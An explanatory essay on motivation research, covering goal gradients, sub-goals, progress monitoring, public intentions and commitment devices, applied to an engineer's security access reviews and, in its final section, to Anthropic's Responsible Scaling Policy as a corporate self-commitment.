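Closing old accounts gives an engineer little sense of progress, because next quarter's access list will be just as long. A manager can make progress visible by dividing the work into smaller targets, or by asking the engineer to count the closed accounts and report the number. On average, these methods make people do more. But in some experiments, people put in less effort once they felt they were making progress, or once somebody had noticed their good intentions.

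### Effort near the end of a task

In the 1930s the psychologist Clark Hull timed rats on a straight runway and found that they ran faster the closer they came to the food, a pattern psychologists call the *goal gradient*. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) looked for it in people using a café loyalty card that earned a free coffee after ten purchases. Numbered stamps let them track nearly 10,000 purchases on 949 completed cards. The gap between purchases shrank by about 0.7 days, or 20 per cent, from the start of the card to the end. The average card took 24.6 days to fill, but would have taken 29.4 at its opening pace.

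Customers slowed down again after collecting the free coffee and then sped up towards the next one. A growing coffee habit could explain the initial speeding up, but not this pattern. Similarly, people who rated songs on a website in return for gift certificates visited more often and rated more songs per visit as they got closer to a certificate.

Kivetz and colleagues explain this with a measure of how far away the goal seems:

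d = (r − n) / r

Effort rises as d, the proportion of a task that remains, falls from 1 to 0. It is calculated as d = (r − n)/r, where r is the number of steps a person thinks the task requires and n is the number already completed. Because d is a proportion, a false head start should help. Researchers gave some customers a 12-stamp coffee card with two stamps already on it, so that they still had to buy ten coffees but began at d = 0.83 instead of 1. Their median time to finish was 10 days, compared with 15 for customers with an ordinary card, according to Columbia Business School. *The Endowed Progress Effect* reports that more people finished an eight-step task, and finished it sooner, when researchers presented it as ten steps with two complete.

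### The slump in the middle

In *Understanding Motivation*, Bonezzi describes research with C. Miguel Brendl and Matteo De Angelis in which people were often least motivated about halfway to a goal. Their explanation is that people early in a task compare the next step with what they have already done, while people near the end compare it with what is left. One more step therefore seems large at either end but small in the middle. After five steps of a ten-step task, the next step adds only a fifth to the work done and removes only a fifth of the work left.

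| Step | Share of all work completed so far | Share of remaining work it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 6 | 17% | 20% |
| 8 | 13% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% |

The café customers may have shown no slump because they were thinking about the free coffee all along, and people who only look ahead should only speed up. Because this account allows for either a slump or no slump, it is hard to refute unless researchers control whether people focus on the progress they have made or on what remains. PsyPost's *Sticking to our goals* describes a loyalty-card experiment that did this. Customers far from the reward were more motivated by a card that emphasised the purchases they had made, and customers close to it by a card that emphasised the purchases remaining. In Kellogg Insight's *Mastering Motivation*, Brendl likewise advises looking back early in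 a task and ahead towards the end.

Comparing themselves with others might also help people midway through a goal, but *Stuck in the Shell* found that people avoid comparison at that point because they fear others are doing better. If engineers can choose whether to open a chart of each team's progress, they may therefore stop looking at it when they need it.

### Smaller goals

Sub-goals give a long task more endings and shorter middles. They may also help people believe they can complete the whole task, a belief psychologists call *self-efficacy*. The classic evidence is a 1981 experiment by Albert Bandura and Dale Schunk on schoolchildren learning arithmetic. *Savings subgoals and reference points* cites it among the studies in which sub-goals increased self-efficacy, interest in the task and persistence. But the experiment was small, as were most field studies of sub-goals before 2022,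 which had 70 or fewer people per group.

*A Field Experiment on Subgoal Framing to Boost Volunteering* (Rai, Sharif and colleagues, 2022) reports a far larger test, with 9,108 volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message. Volunteers promise to give 200 hours within a year of joining, but the charity imposes no penalty for falling short. Fewer than 5 per cent of those who had been with the charity for at least a year had met the goal. The researchers presented it to one group as 200 hours in a year, to another as 4 hours every week, and to a third as 8 hours every two weeks. Over 12 weeks, the sub-goals raised volunteering hours by 8 per cent.

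The gain was modest for a charity where nearly all the volunteers missed the annual goal, but the result is unusually trustworthy because the volunteers were doing real work, the charity's computers measured their hours, and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. The experiment also resembles unrewarded upkeep in one way, since the volunteers received no bonus or fine based on their hours.

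Reaching a sub-goal can also make people complacent. In 2008, On Amir and Dan Ariely found in laboratory studies that markers of progress sometimes reduced motivation and performance, because people who had reached a marker felt free to rest. Rai and colleagues cite a suggestion that this complacency matters less in long tasks, where people's attention should return to the overall goal. Their result is consistent with that, since any complacency among the volunteers was too weak to cancel the benefit over 12 weeks.

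Missing a sub-goal can also lead people to give up. Dieters who exceed their daily limit often abandon the diet for the rest of the day, which researchers call the "what-the-hell effect". More frequent sub-goals create more chances for this to happen. This may be why the two-week goal had a more lasting benefit than the weekly one at Crisis Text Line, since volunteers who skipped a busy week could still make up the hours in the next. In an online experiment by the economist Koch and colleagues, people with daily goals worked harder than people with weekly ones. But when participants also had to do some of the task every day, even though this took less than a minute, so many dropped out that performance fell.

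Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017), in *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change*, reviewed 141 papers of randomised trials and concluded that goals should be difficult but achievable. One way to keep a hard goal achievable is to build in slack, which Sharif and Shu (2019) call an *emergency reserve*. For example, a goal of going to the gym seven days a week with two emergency days off requires as many visits as a goal of five days. In one field study and four laboratory studies, people with a reserve were more likely to persist after a failure and did better in the long run than people with an equivalent goal and no slack. Those with a reserve felt they had made more progress, and so stayed more committed.

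### Recording and reporting progress

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 experiments with almost 20,000 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned some people to a programme that prompted them to monitor their progress, for instance with a food diary or step counter, and others to a programme with less monitoring or none.

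On average the programmes improved people's results by 0.40 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the typical person in a monitoring programme did better than about 66 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if monitoring had no effect. The true figure may be lower, because small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. A statistical correction for this reduced the estimate to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues think the correction goes too far when results vary as much as these did. The 70 studies with adequate samples averaged 0.33. The true effect is probably between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations.

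The effect depended on what people did with the information:

| How people monitored their progress | Average effect |
|---|---|
| In public, such as at a group weigh-in | 0.55 |
| In private, then reported to someone | 0.47 |
| In private, without reporting it | 0.19 |
| With a written or other physical record | 0.43 |
| Without a record | 0.29 |

These comparisons are between different experiments, so they are weaker evidence than the overall average. A programme with public weigh-ins may also offer more encouragement, and programmes that ask for reports probably tend to ask for records too. Still, the gap between reported and unreported monitoring is large, and it is consistent with the argument in Byrnes's essay that other people's approval keeps plans going. Harkin and colleagues list other possible reasons for the gap, including a sense of accountability and a wish to give the experimenters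 the result they wanted.

People improved mainly in whatever they monitored. Tracking a behaviour, such as snacking, changed it by 0.79 standard deviations, but the effect on outcomes such as weight was 0.14 and not statistically significant. Tracking outcomes improved them by 0.62 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on any particular behaviour.

### Progress as an excuse

A sense of progress can also make people ease off. Fishbach and Dhar (2005), in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, asked 45 women who wanted to lose weight to mark the distance to their ideal weight on a scale. The scale ran to 25 pounds for some, which made the distance look short, and to 5 pounds for others, which made it look long. When the women then chose between a chocolate bar and an apple as a parting gift, 85 per cent of those whose goal looked close took the chocolate, compared with 58 per cent of the others.

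In a second study, 40 undergraduates wrote down how long they had studied the previous day, on a form where an earlier student had apparently entered either 30 minutes or five hours. Those who saw the low figure felt they were making more progress. They had not studied significantly longer than the others, but they were more interested in going out, watching television and having fun, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale.

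Fishbach and Dhar argue that the same action can have opposite effects depending on how a person interprets it. A student who sees studying as progress toward a goal has an excuse to stop, while one who sees it as a sign that the goal matters to them has a reason to continue. They add that planning to make progress later can give people an excuse to lapse now, since people are optimistic about what they will do. Both samples were small, and both differences only just reached statistical significance. Choosing one chocolate bar is also weak evidence of whether someone gives up a diet.

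The goal gradient seems to predict the reverse, since the café customers sped up when a false head start made the goal look closer. One difference is that a stamp could only mean progress towards a free coffee, whereas the dieters had two conflicting goals and a tempting alternative in front of them. An engineer choosing between an access review and a product deadline is more like the dieters.

Monitoring sometimes backfires outside the laboratory. Harkin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who measured their sun exposure with an ultraviolet meter spent more time in the sun, protected themselves less and got worse sunburn than people without a meter. Perhaps reassuring readings made them feel safe. If so, a safety dashboard could also make people less careful.

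### Announcing an intention

In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) found that telling people about a plan hindered it, though it might be expected to help for the same reasons as reporting progress. Their experiments with German students examined intentions that form part of an identity, such as reading law journals in order to become a lawyer.

In the first experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter either read them or said the page had been included by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose intentions had been read reported acting on them on an average of 1.9 days, compared with 2.7 days for the rest. The next experiment measured work directly. Law students who had said they would make the most of their opportunities to study spent 41.5 minutes on practice cases if the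 experimenter had noticed that answer, and 45.7 minutes if not.

In a third experiment, students could study a video of a therapy session. Among those strongly committed to becoming clinical psychologists, students whose intention the experimenter had noticed watched for 28 minutes, while the others watched for 39. Students with weak commitment watched for about 31 minutes in both conditions. In the last experiment, 24 law students rated how much they felt like a jurist, and those who had told a group about their intentions felt more like one. Gollwitzer and colleagues conclude that having their intentions recognized gives people a premature sense of being who they want to become, so they feel less need to do the work.

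The experiments included between 24 and 63 students each, and the 11-minute gap comes from only 13 people. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *When goals are known* (Klein and colleagues, 2019), the nearest later work, found instead that people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, when they told it to someone of higher status. It included four studies with 890 participants in all. In one laboratory study, described in The Lantern, a doctoral student heard people's goals for a test. He was presented either as an expert, wearing a suit, or as a community college student, wearing jeans. People who told the expert did better. Telling someone of lower status did not help, and neither did keeping the goal private, according to Ohio State News' *Share your goals* (2019).

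Klein told Medical Xpress (2019) that the popular advice to keep goals secret oversimplifies a single article that most studies contradict. Epton and colleagues' review supports Klein. It found that goals work best when people set them publicly, face to face and as a group.

These results are compatible with Gollwitzer's. Klein's participants worried about how the listener would judge them, whereas in Gollwitzer's first three experiments the experimenter noticed the intention but gave no sign of caring whether the student carried it out. An audience may help if it can hold people to a goal but do harm if it only admires them for having one.

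### Why reporting work differs from announcing it

The timing of approval can reconcile most of Harkin's results with Gollwitzer's. Any approval for a progress report depends on work already done, but people who announce a plan get approval before they start and keep it even if they do nothing. The engineer in the earlier example would do an access review only for an immediate reward, which a colleague's praise can provide if it comes when the review is complete. If the praise came last week, when the engineer announced the plan, the review still doesn't seem worth doing today. It may seem even less worthwhile than before, because an engineer who already feels conscientious has less to gain from finishing.

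No experiment has compared announcements with reports in this way, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest two related remedies, which they did not test either. People could say how often or to what standard they intend to act, so that the audience can easily check, or they could add an if-then plan for starting the work whether or not anyone has praised it.

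Fishbach and Dhar's results are also compatible with Harkin's because honest monitoring often brings bad news. People seldom check their progress unless someone prompts them, and many who check will find that they are behind and try harder. The scale in the chocolate experiment gave the dieters a flattering picture of their weight but no new information about it. How people interpret their progress may matter less over months than in those few minutes, since Harkin and colleagues found almost equal effects when people compared themselves with a future target (0.41) and with their own past (0.43).

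A manager can still word progress reports to emphasise commitment over achievement. Reporting that "We have closed 80 per cent of the old accounts" can encourage staff to ease off, because it describes something they have achieved. The manager could instead write "We check every account, every quarter", which is a commitment that staff would break by missing the checks in any quarter.

### Work that never finishes

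Access reviews have no last step, so the goal gradient does not apply to them directly, and there is no halfway slump. In the formula, if r is endless, d stays at 1 however many reviews the engineer completes. Urminsky points out in Chicago Booth's *Going Goal* that people often cannot tell how far each step has taken them. This is also true of access reviews, because nobody knows how much closing an account reduces the chance of a theft.

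A company can create an end point by setting a quarterly target, but this also brings the disadvantages of the gradient. Engineers are likely to leave much of the work until the last weeks and slow down again once the quarter ends. If they do all their checking in the last week of a 13-week quarter, an account that is no longer needed stays open for about six and a half weeks on average. With a check every two weeks, the average is about one week. Short cycles therefore suit security as well as motivation, and the volunteers' results suggest that two weeks is better than one. An emergency reserve could allow one late check per quarter, as long as the engineers add the missed accounts to the next check, but some accounts would then stay open for up to four weeks.

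The findings on recording and reporting carry over better. In Harkin and colleagues' analysis, the length of a programme made no difference to its effect, and some of the goals required continuing upkeep. Monitoring helped people control their blood pressure (0.63) and blood sugar (0.51), which patients have to keep doing for years. But those patients can see from their readings whether their efforts are working. A security team can count only its own activity, and counting an activity mainly produces more of it. Counting reviews would probably lead to more reviews, but engineers could raise the count by approving every account without looking. A better measure would be the number of unneeded accounts that a second person later finds in a sample of the list.

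Goals about how to do the work don't need an end point. In a meta-analysis, *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport*, these *process goals* had the largest effect on performance, 1.36 standard deviations. That figure is too large to expect in an office, and it comes from a review of only 27 studies. In an access review, a process goal would be to ask the owner of every account what they last used it for.

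The warning about announcements applies to companies only by analogy. A published plan such as Anthropic's safety roadmap can bring praise before anyone has done the work, but a company lacks a student's sense of identity, and journalists can later ask what happened. Gollwitzer's experiments lasted a week at most, and Fishbach and Dhar measured choices made within minutes. The evidence in favour of reporting is broader and covers longer periods, yet all but one of Harkin's 138 studies concerned health, where people who stopped monitoring mostly put themselves at risk. An engineer who stops reviewing access lists saves time while putting the company and the public at risk.

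## Do commitment devices work for individuals?

An engineer who expects no praise for an access review can create another incentive by agreeing beforehand to lose something if the review isn't finished on time. Researchers have tested commitment devices like this on savers, smokers, office workers and gym members, and the average results were mostly good. But few people accept the strictest devices, and in two of the trials more than half of the people who accepted them lost money.

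### Binding a rival and binding oneself

The economists Thomas Schelling and Robert Strotz developed the idea separately in the mid-1950s. Schelling, writing about bargaining, argued that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up options, as a general does by burning the bridge behind his army so that the enemy can no longer hope it will retreat. Strotz wrote about people whose preferences change over time. Someone who foresees giving in to a temptation may want to restrict their later choices. The usual illustration is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

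A commitment device aimed at oneself can work in secret, while one aimed at a rival works only if the rival sees it and believes the person who made the commitment can't back out. A device aimed at oneself can also allow exceptions for emergencies, as long as temptation doesn't count as an emergency.

Any commitment device has four parts. The *act* is what the person promises to do or avoid, and the *stake* is what they lose by breaking the promise. The *referee* decides whether they have broken it. The *exit* is any way to get out of the promise without losing the stake. For example, an engineer might promise to finish the quarterly access review by Friday and hand a colleague $50. The colleague checks a sample of the list and returns the money if they find no unneeded accounts. A doctor's note cancels the deal.

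This is a *hard* device, because breaking the promise costs money. Devices that make the tempting choice impossible are also hard. With a *soft* device, a person who breaks the promise loses only self-respect or the respect of others, as when the engineer tells the colleague about the Friday deadline but hands over nothing. Many real devices mix the two. A smoker who gives money to a bank employee every week may fear the employee's disapproval as well as losing the money.

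### How large must the deposit be?

In the earlier example, the engineer skips a review that takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit later, because with β at 0.5 it is worth −1 on the day. Now suppose that skipping it also means losing a deposit, D, tomorrow. β halves that loss, as it halves the later benefit, so skipping is worth −0.5D. The engineer does the review if D is above 2. For an effort of c today and a later benefit of b, the rule is:

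D > c/β − b

| Weight on everything after today (β) | Value of the review on the day | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | any amount |
| 0.5 | −1 | more than 2 |
| 0.4 | −2 | more than 5 |
| 0.3 | −3 | more than 10 |

The necessary deposit rises steeply with present bias, partly because a very present-biased person also cares less about losing money tomorrow.

Even a deposit that looks ample can fail. Suppose the engineer puts down 3, but the access list is so messy that the review takes 9 units of effort. Doing the review is now worth −9 + 5 = −4, while skipping it is worth −1.5. The engineer skips it, loses the deposit and ends up worse off than with no device. Only a deposit above 8 would have led the engineer to do the review.

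### Trials with savers, smokers and workers

The best-known trial tested a savings account that restricted withdrawals but didn't make clients risk forfeiting money. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, designed the account with a small rural bank in the Philippines. Clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was the only difference. To withdraw early, a client needed a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or official proof of having moved away. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

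The researchers followed 1,777 clients, randomly assigned to three groups. Marketers visited one group to encourage saving and offer the account, visited a second to encourage saving without offering the account, and left the third alone. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account. After six months, average savings at the bank had risen by 47 per cent in the group assigned to the offer, relative to the group that nobody visited. After a year, they had risen by 82 per cent, or 411 pesos (about $8), on the same comparison. These averages include the people who turned the account down.

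The comparison with the second group is less impressive. The average gain after a year was 288 pesos, which could plausibly be due to chance. A few very large balances make the averages imprecise, so Ashraf and colleagues also counted how many people had increased their savings by more than a fifth. That share was 6.4 percentage points higher with the account than with encouragement alone, a statistically significant difference.

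The account stopped people from withdrawing money but didn't make them deposit any. Half of the accounts never received a second deposit. The bank also offered automatic transfers, which would have solved this, but only two of the 202 clients chose them, and many said they didn't use their other account regularly enough. The clients who did save seem to have liked the restriction. Of 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year, owners left 109 locked for another term, although some of that may have been inertia.

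Some smokers at the same bank took a greater risk by staking their own money on quitting. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) studied 2,000 smokers, 781 of whom were offered this contract. Those who signed put at least 50 pesos (about $1) into an account, and a bank employee usually came by each week to collect more. After six months they were due to take a urine test for nicotine, and anyone who failed or missed it lost the whole balance to charity.

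Only 83 people, or 11 per cent, signed. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. The researchers gave most weight to a second test at twelve months, which came with little warning and had no deposit at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom 9 to 15 per cent passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who never took the test.

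The signers alone can't account for that 3.4-point effect. At twelve months, 21 of the 83 passed, which is 2.7 per cent of everyone who received the offer, so they would account for only 2.7 points even if none of them would have quit otherwise. The rest may be chance, since the estimate is only just statistically significant. The offer may also have encouraged some people who turned it down to quit anyway, a possibility that Giné and colleagues raise. Karlan, who worked on both the savings and smoking trials, disclosed that he was president of a company offering commitment contracts online.

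An access review is more like office work than quitting smoking. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, ran a data-entry office in India for 13 months and paid workers for each field they entered accurately. On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. They earned their normal rate if they reached it and half that rate on everything they had done if they missed it. A target could therefore lower a worker's pay for a given amount of work but never raise it.

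Workers who were present nevertheless chose a target 36 per cent of the time. Having the option raised average output by 2 per cent, which implies a rise of about 6 per cent when workers used it. Raising output that much with higher pay would have taken an 18 per cent increase in the rate. Accuracy didn't suffer, and workers were no less productive the next day. They missed their own targets only 2.6 per cent of the time. The researchers kept offering the choice throughout the eight months of this part of the study, so the results don't show whether workers would have kept up the effort without it.

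A trial at the headquarters of a large American company followed employees for long enough to show whether a commitment device's effect lasts after the device ends. According to Chicago Policy Review's *More Money, More Pounds (Off)*, the researchers gave 500 of 1,000 employees free membership of the company gym and $10 for each visit. The payments stopped after four weeks, and some employees could then stake their own money on continuing to exercise. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015), in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, found that the payments alone had only a small lasting effect, but that the change was still detectable several years later among employees who were also offered the commitment contract. These employees had just been paid to exercise for a month, so the trial doesn't show that the contract would have worked without the payments.

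### Why so few people sign

Most people offered a commitment device in the two Philippine trials turned it down. David Laibson, whose formula introduced β, argued in 2015 that present-biased people may have good reason to avoid commitments, because even a modest loss of flexibility can outweigh the benefit.

The engineer's example shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that something outside the engineer's control, such as a system failure, prevents the review, and that the deposit has no exit. Seen from the day before, signing brings a 70 per cent chance of gaining 10 − 6 = 4 and a 30 per cent chance of losing the deposit. With β at 0.5, a deposit just above 2 is enough, so the expected gain is about 2.8 − 0.6 = 2.2 and the engineer should sign. With β at 0.3, the deposit has to exceed 10. The expected result is then slightly below zero, and the engineer does better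 to refuse. (β shrinks the gain and the loss equally on the day before, so it doesn't affect the decision except through the size of the deposit.)

Inconvenience also puts people off. When the bank sent someone to collect smokers' deposits, 12 per cent of those who received an offer signed, compared with 4 per cent when they had to go to a branch. People may be more willing to accept a penalty that fits into something they already do. Giné and colleagues cite an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. Their work improved, though they didn't always choose the best dates.

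Soft devices avoid some of these problems, because a person who fails through bad luck loses little. In Save More Tomorrow, an American pension scheme, employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises and can cancel whenever they like. Ashraf and colleagues report that members typically stayed in the scheme, and that their saving rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of income over 40 months. Employees chose whether to join, so some of that increase may reflect who joined. The scheme also relies on inertia, since members keep saving unless they cancel. Inertia doesn't help with the access review, which an engineer has to act to complete.

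*Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared a soft device with a hard one for HIV testing in Malawi. Booking an appointment made people more likely to get tested, whereas many who staked money on getting tested lost it. An appointment also serves as a reminder and sets a time, like the cue in an if-then plan, so its benefit need not come from a fear of letting the clinic down. Savers elsewhere have also responded to having a peer monitor their deposits, with no money at stake.

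### Deposits that are too small

People who do sign up often choose a stake that won't make them keep their commitment. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a savings account in the Philippines that addressed the main weakness of the locked one. Clients promised to deposit a fixed amount every week or two and chose a penalty they would pay to charity if they broke the promise. John randomly offered this account to half of 913 low-income people and a locked account to another quarter. Everyone, including the control group, received a savings plan and a free ordinary account.

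By the dates people had set for their goals, about four months later on average, the instalment account had raised average savings by 585 pesos, compared with 148 for the locked account. But 55 per cent of those who signed up for instalments defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

| Device | Share who accepted | What happened to those who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | Half never made a second deposit |
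| Deposit on quitting smoking (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 66% lost their deposits |
| Savings instalments with a chosen penalty (John) | 27% | 55% defaulted and paid the penalty |
| Pay target (Kaur and colleagues) | 36% of the times workers could choose | Workers missed 2.6% of their targets |

Nearly all clients either stopped paying straight after the opening deposit or completed the plan. Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well, because illness and lost income would have interrupted payments at various points. John thinks the penalties were too weak, and 80 per cent of clients had chosen the smallest one the bank allowed. Some clients may also have been too optimistic about their income or disagreed about money at home.

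People can make this mistake by misjudging their own present bias only slightly. Suppose the engineer's β is 0.5 but the engineer believes it is 0.55. The formula then gives a required deposit of about 0.9 (6/0.55 − 10), so the engineer signs a contract with a deposit of 1. The deposit actually needs to be more than 2, so the engineer skips the review and loses the money. An engineer who believed β was 0.6 or higher would see no need for a deposit and would lose nothing. The people most likely to be harmed are therefore those who know they have a problem but underestimate it.

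The smokers' deposits fit this account too. Those who passed the six-month test had saved an average of 1,080 pesos, while those who failed had saved 277. But smokers who had already relapsed had little reason to keep adding to money they were about to lose, so the small balances may have been as much a result of failure as a cause of it.

The data-entry workers chose their own stakes far better than the savers did, perhaps because they had more practice. They had tried working with and without targets during training and could choose a new target each time the option came up, whereas the savers made one choice that had to last for months. A day's typing is also much easier to predict than four months of household expenses. The comparison suggests that people should begin with short commitments and adjust the stake as they learn, although no trial has compared short and long contracts for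 the same task.

### Does signing show that someone needs help?

Economists often treat demand for commitment devices as evidence of present bias, since a person without that bias would have no reason to restrict their own choices. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), including all three researchers from the earlier gym trial, tested this assumption with gym contracts in *Who Chooses Commitment?*. Many of the 1,248 participants accepted contracts to exercise more and then did exercise more, but about half of those people also accepted contracts to go to the gym less.

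Anyone who wanted help to exercise more would seem to have little reason to also want a contract that discouraged it. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, and some may have agreed just because someone asked. Whether people signed had little connection with how present-biased they were, or thought they were. When the researchers told people about time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell.

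John's findings make that last result less surprising. People in John's study who better understood their own present bias were less likely to sign, and less likely to default if they did. John's explanation is that they could see the commitment was too weak for them. People may therefore become less likely to sign a contract as they come to know themselves better, even if a stronger contract would help them.

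Evidence from the data-entry office supports the older view. Some workers typed much more on payday, when the reward was close, than earlier in the week, which gave Kaur and colleagues an independent sign of present bias. Workers with an above-average payday effect chose targets about 14 percentage points more often than the others. Having the option raised their output but not the others'. The gap in target choice widened with experience and was 20 points after two months. Many workers had experimented with targets early on, which resembles the confused demand in the gym study.

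The results of the savings trials are less clear. Ashraf and colleagues asked people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who showed present bias, meaning they were impatient in the first choice but not the second, were 16 percentage points more likely to open a locked account. The difference for men was small and not statistically significant. John found that present bias on its own did not predict who signed, but it did predict who defaulted.

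Accepting a commitment device once is therefore weaker evidence that someone needs it than accepting it repeatedly after seeing the results. Carrera and colleagues estimate that their contracts left people worse off overall, and that paying people for each gym visit would have increased exercise as much at a lower cost to society. An employer could likewise pay engineers for each completed review, though they might then rush reviews to collect the money.

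### Choosing the referee and the stake

Someone other than the person who made the promise should judge whether it was kept. In the smoking and instalment trials, the bank checked compliance and the forfeited money went to charity, so the bank didn't gain by ruling that someone had failed. For an access review, the referee could be an engineer on another team who knows which accounts are still needed and wouldn't gain if the deposit were forfeited.

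The referee also needs a test that is hard to pass without doing the work. Smokers knew the date of the six-month test up to four weeks in advance, and could pass by abstaining for a few days. Of the 29 who passed it, only 14 passed again at twelve months, when they had a day or two's notice. Some had probably relapsed, but others may never have quit. An engineer who knows which accounts the referee will check could tidy up only those, so the referee should choose the sample after the deadline.

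Referees also have to deal fairly with accidents. Six of the urine tests at six months gave an unreadable result, probably because of a tuberculosis drug, and the bank refunded the one affected contract holder. Refunds like this make larger stakes acceptable. In the example with a 30 per cent chance of a system failure, the very present-biased engineer refused a deposit of just over 10 because of the risk of losing it by accident. If the referee could confirm the failure and return the money, signing would have an expected gain of 2.8. But a refund for being busy would defeat the purpose, since an engineer who wants to skip a review can nearly always claim to be busy.

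The deposit should be large enough to work even when the task takes more effort than usual. For the engineer with β at 0.5, a deposit of 3 is enough to motivate a review that takes 6 units of effort, but a review that takes 9 units requires a deposit of more than 8. A company could suggest a larger amount as the default, since most of John's savers chose the minimum. It could also divide the quarterly review into six fortnightly checks, each with its own smaller deposit. Missing one check would then cost the engineer about a sixth as much, and the next deposit could be raised if the last one had been too small.

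None of this will bring in engineers who don't think they have a problem. Some engineers who know they have a severe problem will also refuse, because the deposit on offer is too small to help them or because they can't afford to lose a larger one. Making everyone accept a stake has drawbacks too. When Kaur and colleagues imposed targets on workers, the higher targets raised output, but workers missed 9 to 14 per cent of them and didn't earn significantly more. A company that wants every engineer to take part could first book each engineer and a colleague for a fixed hour of access reviews every fortnight, then offer deposits only to those who still miss these appointments.

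## Can an AI company bind itself?

An AI company that promises not to build a dangerous model usually has no one else to enforce the promise, unlike an engineer who stakes $50 on an access review and lets a colleague decide whether to return the money. The company writes the promise, interprets it, judges whether it has kept it and can amend it when it becomes inconvenient. The executives who made the promise may also leave before the company has to act on it, and their successors may never have agreed with it.

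A company has one advantage over a person. When it publishes a promise, every employee can read what the leadership has said it wants, so anyone who cares about the goal can hold colleagues to it. The best-documented case is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that it was the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company and that 11 others had followed by early 2026. The policy matched levels of danger with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. If a model was about to need the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and releasing models until they were. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*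 (2025), Anthropic still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

This was a soft commitment, because Anthropic would lose no money by breaking it and its own executives judged whether the company had complied. Anthropic could get out of it by amending the policy or by using an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, of October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

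The 2023 clause, like the rule that let Filipino savers withdraw their money early if they had a hospital bill, depended on a rare event that would be hard to fake. The wider clause depended on something likely to happen in any competitive industry, and Anthropic itself would judge whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent.

Anthropic also amended the policy often, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records:

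| Version | Date | Changes to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause; full tests after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
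| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; a roadmap and risk reports instead |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Most of these changes have a sensible explanation. Anthropic found, for example, that testing every three months took time that teams should have spent improving the tests. The May 2025 change is harder to assess. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with a biological weapon were more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. That may be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

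Later that month Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against dangerous requests and tighter security for model weights. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low.

Fear of such weapons had already delayed one release. In February 2025, members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make such weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the model for nearly a week of tests, which showed it was less capable than the team had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells the episode from a Bloomberg report, describes the decision as painful for Amodei. A pause of months or years would have been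 a much harder test, and Anthropic never faced one under the old policy.

### What the promise changed inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0 of its policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is an unusually frank account of how a safety promise affects a company from the inside, but he is also defending his own work, and he is married to Anthropic's president.

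Karnofsky writes that he never expected companies to pause voluntarily while others raced ahead. He wanted the policy to push companies to work hard on their safeguards, since a company that had publicly said which ones it needed would be embarrassed not to have them ready. He also hoped that governments would later require what companies were already doing.

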